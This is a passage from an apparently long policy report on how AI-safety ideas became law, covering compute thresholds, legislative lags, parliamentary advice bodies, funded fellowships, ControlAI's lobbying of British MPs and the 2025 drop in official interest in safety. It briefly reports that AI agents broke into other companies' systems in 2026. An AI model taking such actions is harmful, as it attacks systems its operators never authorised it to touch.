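The more demanding parts seem to have been dropped repeatedly because of political obstacles more than a failure to understand the tests. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, offers limited evidence for this. It codes past American AI measures by public concern and cost to industry. All three measures with high public concern and low or moderate cost passed. Of five measures that experts favoured but that were expensive and attracted little public concern, four failed. Eight cases coded by one team can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits both California and New York, where publication requirements survived and the power to stop a release did not.

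### The lag from May 2023

The table shows the months elapsed since 24 May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues posted their paper, and how many times models' time horizons would double in that time at the slower and faster rates given earlier.

| Step | Date | Months after the paper | Doublings, one every 7 months | Doublings, one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | 19 September 2023 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
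| OpenAI's framework | 18 December 2023 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 17 May 2024 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 14 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 26 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| EU duties on the most powerful models apply | 2 August 2025 | 26 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| California's SB 53 signed | 29 September 2025 | 28 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
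| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 31 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| EU can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 38 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 43 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Illinois's audits begin | 2028 | 55 or more | 7.9 or more | 13.8 or more |

A company that wanted to adopt the idea took four months to do so. California could penalise a large developer for lacking a framework, or for not following its own, only after 31 months, and the EU could enforce its more detailed duties only after 38. Over those 38 months, time horizons would have grown about 43-fold at the slower rate and more than 700-fold at the faster one.

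Much of that wait was deliberate. The AI Act entered into force 14 months after the paper, and its timetable then allowed another 24 months before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Those 24 months were the largest single part of the European delay, and legislators' understanding of AI risk does not explain them. New York set its law to take effect a year after it was signed. Companies need some time to prepare, and the AI Office needed time to hire people and get the Code written.

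The doublings show how far models advanced in the meantime, but not how outdated the rule became. A duty to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks applies equally to 2023 and 2026 models, provided the tests get harder. Rules that contain a number are more likely to become outdated.

### Compute thresholds, a quick success that aged

A law about "the most powerful models" has to define them. In July 2023, Anderljung and other researchers suggested that a simple definition could use the amount of computation in training, and gave 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example. President Biden's executive order, issued less than four months later on 30 October, included that number. EU negotiators settled on 10<sup>25</sup> in December. Almost no other research in the citation records was taken up as quickly.

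There were good reasons to base the threshold on training compute. More training compute had fairly reliably produced more capable models, so it gave a rough idea of danger before anyone knew how to test for it. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Because large training runs are very expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

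The calculation is also easy. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

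The order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> was aimed at the next generation of models, since no known model had reached it in 2023, while GPT-4 had probably passed 10<sup>25</sup>. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and it covered very large computing clusters, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

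In September 2024, less than a year after the order, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering to improve its answers. Developers call this extra computation during use "inference compute". *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime relies on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if more compute at the time of use can raise a model's abilities, a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it. He notes that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

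Legislators could try to count both training and inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting unusually heavy use of inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. In its example, a thousandfold excess in inference compute counts as about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and run with that excess would then count as 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above both thresholds.

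The difficulty is that a developer fixes training compute once, while each customer can choose how long the model reasons. Ord's alternative avoids this by keeping the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup>, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. But the lower threshold would cover many more developers, and a high threshold was attractive partly because it spared them.

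Developers can exploit the gap only so far. Ord points out that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of extra computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* adds that heavy inference makes every interaction more expensive, which discourages companies from using it to avoid the law. The cost is a stronger deterrent for a chatbot with millions of users than for a model that a developer runs mainly for its own research, where a few very expensive answers may be worth it. The largest developers almost certainly pass 10<sup>25</sup> in training anyway, so the gap matters most for smaller or more efficient models.

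The European threshold has also started to catch more models than its drafters may have wanted. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it regularly. No single threshold can satisfy both the critics who want a higher one, to spare models that are no longer exceptional, and those who want a lower one, to catch models that reason at length.

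Compliance with even a well-chosen threshold would be hard to check. The same study found that neither regime had an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reported, or to detect that a developer had avoided the threshold by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

### How to change a number

The drafters knew that the thresholds would age and provided for changes in different ways.

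| Text | Threshold | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The Commerce Department, whenever it chose | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Still 10<sup>25</sup> in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency starting by 2027 | No change yet |

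The American order was the easiest to update because Commerce could have replaced the number with a different technical test at any time, without a vote in Congress. It never did, and the threshold lasted less than 15 months because a new president could revoke the order just as easily. The number remained in state law.

In the EU, Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This avoids reopening the whole Act, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that no formula adjusts the number automatically, so the Commission has to decide to make each change.

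The Act has another safeguard, which critics of the threshold often overlook. Passing 10<sup>25</sup> only creates a presumption that a model is in the most powerful class. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. A small model that becomes dangerous by reasoning for hours could therefore come under the full rules without a change in the law, if someone at the AI Office notices it and makes the case, which again depends on specialists.

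Changes in the law can also undo protections. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists among its sources Colorado's repeal and replacement of its AI statute and a 2026 EU regulation that amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The regulation postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Amending the Act took about eight months, so European procedure can be fairly quick when governments agree.

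### How long legislation takes

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. Several measures took over a year from proposal to enactment, including three that took 664, 445 and 435 days.

None of the three measures concerned frontier AI. The slowest was about research fellowships at the National Weather Service, and the others were about training government buyers and combating human trafficking. These examples don't show how long a typical AI bill takes, but they show that a measure can take almost two years even when it contains little for an AI company to oppose. At the faster doubling rate, time horizons would double more than five times in 664 days.

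Looking only at measures that passed also hides the slowest cases, since a bill that never passes has no date of enactment. *GPS-Bench* had a related problem in finding recent outcomes to predict. Successes were known at once, but failures became certain only when the legislature adjourned, so a count of recent results will contain too many successes.

Hung and colleagues also used an AI model to classify how thoroughly each document covered different risks. Of the 684 documents, 123 mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and only 40 described measures against it in any detail. Nine mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with each other, and only one of those covered them in detail. Many of the documents were only proposals, and a short document may deliberately leave the details to an agency. Still, by January 2026, Shevlane and colleagues' idea was well known in Washington but seldom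 in a form that anyone could enforce.

How long even a single law took depends on the starting date. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts about 610 days from the release of ChatGPT to the AI Act's entry into force. Counting from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 gives almost 1,200. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. It would probably not exist without SB 1047, and counting from that bill's introduction gives about 600 days.

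The same study simulates two ways of speeding up the AI Act. Starting a year earlier reduced the model's measure of harm to society by 64.2%, while shortening the two-year rollout by a year reduced it by 30.3%. This is weaker evidence for early legislation than it appears, because most of the difference follows from how the model dates the law's effect. It uses the midpoint of the rollout, so cutting a year from the rollout brings that date forward by only six months, half as much as starting a year earlier. The simulation also assumes that a law written a year earlier would be just as good, which the compute thresholds give reason to doubt.

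### Must law trail technology?

Many people who study technology policy think that law is bound to fall behind technology. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this argument. The "pacing problem" is that laws take years to pass and are revised in small steps, while technology keeps advancing. The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology*, is that when a technology is new, nobody can foresee its harms well enough to regulate it, and by the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on the technology for regulation to be easy.

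The usual reply is that law doesn't need to follow each invention if it regulates effects instead of methods. Fraud laws already apply to a scam written by a chatbot. Similarly, a ban on releasing any model that substantially helps a novice build a biological weapon would apply whether the ability came from a large training run, long reasoning or a technique not yet invented. Ojanen and colleagues explain that the European Commission encourages such technology-neutral drafting because it keeps laws from depending on one technical solution.

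The AI Act does not fit this view well. The Commission wrote the 2021 proposal to be as technology-neutral as possible, but it tied most duties to a system's purpose, assuming that each system would have one. The negotiators then had to add separate duties for general-purpose models, with a technology-specific threshold to determine which ones were covered.

Technology-neutral rules have a drawback too, because they are harder to apply. A company can tell from a compute threshold whether the law covers it, but establishing whether a model "substantially helps" a novice takes testing and argument. If the law doesn't say how much help is substantial, a regulator or court has to decide, and some of the delay moves there from the legislature. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each company write its own definition. That rule will not go out of date, but it constrains a careless developer much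 less than a careful one.

A reasonable compromise is to use compute as a simple first filter and a capability test to decide what safeguards a model needs. The EU comes close to this. Its compute threshold identifies models worth examining, the Act states the duty in general terms, and a Code that is easier to revise describes the tests.

Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European researchers, policymakers and others about these questions in mid-2024. The respondents largely agreed that whether AI rules remain useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical details. The panel was small, with only a handful of members from industry, and its view was a prediction, since the AI Act's duties had not yet begun to apply. The prediction is plausible because a general rule keeps up with technology only if officials can recognise that a new kind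 of model falls under it, and have the staff, access and support from above to tell the company that built it.

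## How legislators learn about AI risk, and who teaches them

Legislators decide how many specialists a regulator can afford and what those specialists may demand from a company. Few legislators have technical training, so most of what they know about AI risk comes from people who set out to inform them. Those people may work for the legislature, a charity or an AI company.

### Advice that legislatures pay for

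The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice that didn't come from the president's agencies or from lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. When a committee asked a question, OTA's staff recruited a panel of outside experts, reviewed the research and published a report that set out options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports. One, in 1983, found very little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening.

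In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The office then had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Some Republicans thought it biased, especially after it questioned President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Members also complained that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late, a delay that would matter even more for advice on AI.

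Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could revive the office by funding it. The House tried in 2019, but the funding was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and summarises existing research. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since assessed generative AI. The team also audits federal science programmes.

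The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller and has lasted longer. It started in 1989, funded by donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for its four-page briefings, which are short enough for an MP to read on the way to a debate. Doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of them, and outside experts check them before publication. POST can't test AI models, so Parliament relies for that on AISI, which is part of the government that Parliament is supposed to scrutinise.

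### Fellows paid by someone else

Charities have filled part of the gap by lending legislators staff. TechCongress has placed engineers and other technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Donors cover the cost, so a senator gets a full-time specialist for free. That specialist can draft a bill, write questions for a hearing and explain afterwards why a company's answer was evasive.

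European programmes offer less direct access. The EU Tech Policy Fellowship, later renamed the Talos Fellowship, trains graduates for AI policy work in Brussels and places many of them in think tanks.

It is hard to tell how much difference fellows make. The programmes can point to bills that fellows worked on, but a senator who asks for an AI fellow probably already wants to do something about AI. Nobody seems to have compared offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

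In late 2023 the news organisation POLITICO made these placements controversial. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, had also set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes the risk of human extinction seriously. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that money from Open Philanthropy and similar groups gave the movement significant leverage over the debate on AI and biosecurity. It quoted one person who called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

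Critics said that one school of thought had bought privileged access to Congress and was steering its attention toward distant catastrophes. They also said that the school's favoured remedies, such as licences for the largest models, would protect leading companies from competition. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy agenda and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it was addressing a shortage of technical staff in government. These replies don't fully answer the charge. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply, so a programme can end up with like-minded fellows without screening for their beliefs. However, the legislator chooses the fellow, supervises the work and can ignore the advice.

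POLITICO then reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the long-established American Association for the Advancement of Science. A senator who turned down a fellow because of Open Philanthropy's views could therefore get one whose funders had more money at stake.

Some critics worried less about who paid than about which issues were left out. Senator Cory Booker told POLITICO that he was concerned about existential risks, but that AI was already selecting résumés and choosing the ads on people's phones. Staff have limited time, and work on engineered pathogens leaves less of it for hiring software.

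Congress's work shows little sign of this crowding out. Its best-known AI law since then, passed in 2025, deals with a present harm by requiring websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined described measures against dangerous capabilities in any detail.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar worry about the public in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about it, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators must also divide their time, so the experiments can't rule out that a fellow's project displaced somebody else's bill.

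### Open letters and hearings

Most legislators never have a fellow in their office, but an open letter can reach all of them and costs almost nothing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Ponca City News' *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk* described it as a boost for lawmakers who were already preparing to act. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he and his staff had met more than 100 chief executives, scientists and other experts.

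The letter made it respectable for politicians to talk about extinction, but it included no guidance on what to put in a bill. In autumn 2023, Schumer held nine closed forums on AI. He and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development but left most decisions about safety rules to committees.

A second letter, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. A signatory then argued in LabourList (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025) that the AI bill promised in Labour's manifesto should make pursuing superintelligence illegal, and that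 AISI was well placed to enforce the ban.

Hearings let legislators ask questions and put the answers on record. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of the UK Parliament, questioned Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy together. Mollick is a business professor who studies practical uses of AI, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Inviting both makes it less likely that members will mistake one view for a consensus, but members with no technical staff still have to judge between them.

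Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the committee later called for a new AI bill. The government is expected to reply to committee reports but doesn't have to follow their recommendations.

### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has run the best-documented campaign to teach legislators directly. Most of the figures on its work come from the organisation or its collaborators.

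Its staff write to parliamentarians they don't know, explain the risk in a meeting and ask them to publicly support a short statement. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, of which 126 were with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

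Before the campaign began, parliamentary staff and MPs told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and progress became easier.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. About three staff did the work. The article's two authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. If each of the three cost £80,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the campaign spent about £320,000 in 16 months, or roughly £2,600 per supporter.

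ControlAI gained Westminster supporters at about 70 a year, which is fast by British standards. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar approach, averaged 45, but it asked politicians to support a bill, which is a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. Signatories to that statement refer to the warnings about extinction, say that superintelligence would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it largely out of loyalty to the party's manifesto.

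Supporters also back the campaign for different reasons. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads it in Parliament, said in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that the UK depended completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include heavy investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat.

According to lgonza, 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Legislators who agree to meet are probably more open to the message, so the rate would probably be lower among legislators in general. Many supporters also seem to have come by other routes. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with newcomers, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 unexplained. Colleagues' introductions probably account for some, and lgonza attributes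 five to ten to emails from constituents.

García Martínez and lgonza credit the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. PauseAI UK, another campaign group, says it proposed a Commons debate held in December 2025, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency and required operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown. Eleven MPs backed it. The government later rejected the idea, but a Liberal Democrat peer revived it in the Lords that September.

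Sobel also introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to neutralise or get around human authorities. This definition won't go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold, but it is broad enough that a model with strong cyberattack skills might already meet it.

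*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach. The next debate on the bill was scheduled for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

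ControlAI has helped produce debates, an amendment and a bill, but it can't point to a change in the law. Its share of the credit is uncertain. García Martínez herself thinks deepfakes and the visible pace of AI made politicians more receptive, and the bill came just after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links new proposals from both parties in Washington to those incidents.

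One of lgonza's comparison cases shows how much more work it can take to pass a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law in the 2000s had well over 100 staff and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Eventually 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the Commons, signed a motion in support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign started.

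ControlAI is now trying its method elsewhere. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) says the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, with fewer than 15 staff. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

### Companies get more meetings

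Technology companies lobby on a much larger scale. For Britain, lgonza used official records of ministers' meetings. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cites a count for Brussels by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

| Measure | Companies | Safety groups and others |
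|---|---|---|
| AI meetings with ministers at the UK's technology department, October 2024 to December 2025 | 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside industry | ControlAI had no meetings |
| Senior European Commission meetings on AI, 2023 | 84 | 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |
| People making the case in Washington | 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024 | About 56 full-time advocates in US AI governance |
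| Money spent in Washington | Lobbying in 2024: $24.4 million by Meta, $1.8 million by OpenAI | Nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, who are not lobbyists |
| Money for the 2026 US elections | Up to $200 million through two new campaign groups | $20 million from Anthropic to a group that favours regulation |

The imbalance is more complicated than it looks in the table. Meta's lobbyists also work on tax, privacy and competition law, and ministers have good reasons to meet companies they may regulate. Companies also don't all want the same thing, since Anthropic is itself an AI developer. Still, companies mostly meet ministers, who can introduce a bill and expect it to pass, while ControlAI mostly meets MPs and peers without that power.

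Money in elections can also affect legislators who already understand the issue. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. A reader commenting on Segerie's essay says the AI industry openly campaigned against him and he lost by about four points, a smaller margin than people had expected. Other legislators could conclude that a safety bill is dangerous for their careers, or that industry attacks do less harm than they feared.

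### What legislators tell pollsters

Campaigners often say that legislators don't understand AI, and in one survey most British MPs agreed. YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. With a sample of that size, the second figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

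UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that only 6% of the MPs surveyed thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI. According to DIGIT, 67% of the MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% were uncomfortable with AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums.

These questions were about AI in general and its everyday uses. An MP who felt well informed about credit scoring might never have heard of a capability evaluation. The survey also predates AISI, the Bletchley summit and an election in which more than half the seats went to new members, so it is a poor guide to what MPs think now.

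Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 US state legislators in 44 states, less than 2% of all state legislators, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Its aim was to explain why AI, which at first seemed a bipartisan subject, may be dividing the parties. This matters to anyone planning briefings, because once a party has a position on AI, a member who accepts a finding may still vote against acting on it.

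No survey seems to have asked a representative sample of national legislators how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, the way AI Impacts asks researchers. Until one does, claims about what legislators believe will depend on what they say in public and on the impressions of people who meet them.

### Is awareness the limit?

Segerie's essay makes a strong claim from such impressions. He argues that researchers have already identified many cheap ways to reduce the danger, and that governments don't impose them because most people in power don't believe there is a serious problem. He places policymakers on a ladder:

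- At level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- At level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
- At level 2, they actively push for safety.
- At level 3, they keep pushing even when it costs them something.

He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He concludes that an extra hour of work does more good in advocacy than in research.

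The estimate rests mainly on two years of his own meetings with European and international institutions. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were below level 0. But he doesn't name the 100 to 1,000 people or say how many he has met, and a third is not a majority. His contacts also aren't a random sample, since a minister who already understands the risk has less need to see him. He admits that he has a stake in the conclusion, because his think tank does this kind of advocacy, and he expects some of his claims to be wrong.

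Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But word searches miss a lot. When a reader had an AI model classify the same submissions by meaning, it found concerns about loss of control or something similar in 108, or 7%. Segerie replied that only about nine discussed extinction or human disempowerment. The submissions are only indirect evidence of what ministers believe, since they came from organisations that chose to write to the UN.

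His evidence from Congress is better. By mid-2026, 40 of its 535 members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023. He says the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period. At that rate, the number would grow about 150-fold in 40 months, so 40 members in mid-2026 would imply fewer than one in early 2023. If "a handful" means five, the number doubled about every 13 months on average, though it may have doubled faster recently. The count may also miss members who understand the problem but haven't discussed it publicly.

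Segerie's argument for moving people from research to advocacy relies partly on an estimate of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety. The estimate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group that had trouble getting funding. García Martínez's similar figure of three to one also comes from Green-Lowe, so it isn't independent confirmation. Judging which group needs more people also requires some idea of what one more researcher or advocate would achieve.

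Other evidence supports part of the argument. City officials in DellaVigna and colleagues' study thought priority from decision-makers would help them more than stronger evidence would. Segerie also cites Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who guessed that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt has since raised the 7% estimate to about 19%, which would still be a large reduction if he is roughly right.

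But some politicians know about the danger and still decline to act, so awareness can't be the only limit. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after months of public argument. President Trump has openly dismissed the need for international guardrails. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has told advocates that many officials abroad have heard about AGI and regard it as an American idea. Segerie answers that advocates need messengers who are independent of American companies. That is reasonable, but it implies that more conversations alone won't be enough.

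Burnham's case shows both the strength and the weakness of the claim. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point, and he promised to make the subject Britain's priority as chair of the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that AISI had briefed him on the risks and that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These conversations seem to have influenced him. But AISI does research, and ControlAI, an advocacy group, says it had briefed the prime minister's office earlier, so his case doesn't show whether researchers or advocates matter more.

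Advocates also need research to choose what to say. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Another commenter on Segerie's essay describes an experiment by Social Change Lab with about 3,500 people. Reading about AI in warfare made them more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. People raised job losses first, but the topic did little to make them act. The signatures on ControlAI's statement suggest that politicians may respond differently from the public.

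ControlAI could have tested the awareness claim with little extra effort. It planned to approach every parliamentarian eventually, so it could have approached them in random order and compared the questions, speeches and votes of those it had reached with those it had not yet reached. It could still do this in a country where it is just starting. Legislators can sign a statement without having to choose between safety and anything else, so the most useful comparison would be a vote on a bill that costs AI companies money.

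## Official interest in AI safety falls in 2025 and returns in 2026

Politicians who accept a warning about AI can later lose interest in it. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. France, which hosted the third meeting in the series in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much more of it to investment and jobs. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, calls the change perhaps the best illustration of how quickly official interest comes and goes. She quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

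Vance used much of his speech to warn that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement dealt too little with national security, so its refusal doesn't suggest that it had stopped worrying about dangerous models.

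Meanwhile the evidence of danger was growing. Bengio and colleagues had published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Twelve days later the US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

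### New names in 2025, much the same work

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already been working mostly on such security dangers. It also kept some of its research on society, including a study published in 2025 and described by The Indian Express, which found that chatbots can sway people's political opinions.

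Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was more hostile when he renamed the American institute CAISI on 3 June, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI also got new tasks, such as assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. But it kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued testing for the same dangers.

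| | UK, 2025 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" | "AI Safety Institute" became "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" |
| Work | The same main tests, with more on crime and no focus on bias | The same main tests, with more on foreign models such as China's DeepSeek |
| People | The staff kept growing | The director left in February, and the head of AI safety stayed |
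| Money | A new grant of £240 million | About $10 million a year, as before |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and it continued | Voluntary, and it continued |

American staff had reason to be nervous in February 2025, when the news site Axios reported that NIST, CAISI's parent body, was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recent hires. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026, cites two people familiar with CAISI who said the agency was still testing models and doing research as it had under President Biden.

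The number of tests barely fell in 2025, even though speeches and institute names suggested that uptake of safety expertise had collapsed. The main change that year was that governments became less willing to make rules. Britain's Labour government had promised binding requirements for the most powerful models but kept postponing the bill. The worst damage to CAISI came in 2026, when politicians were worried about AI again.

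### Why interest fell

Whittlestone suggests several explanations, including new governments, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, but the dates help distinguish between them.

New leadership explains the change in America better than in France or Britain. Before the election, Trump's party had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. France had the same president before and after Bletchley, and Britain's new government had come to power promising more AI regulation than the old one.

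Competition with China affected all of them. Three weeks before the Paris summit, DeepSeek released a free model that came close to the best American ones, which gave politicians a reason to see any new rule as help for a rival. But the competition was just as strong in autumn 2026, when interest in safety had returned, so it can't keep safety off the agenda on its own.

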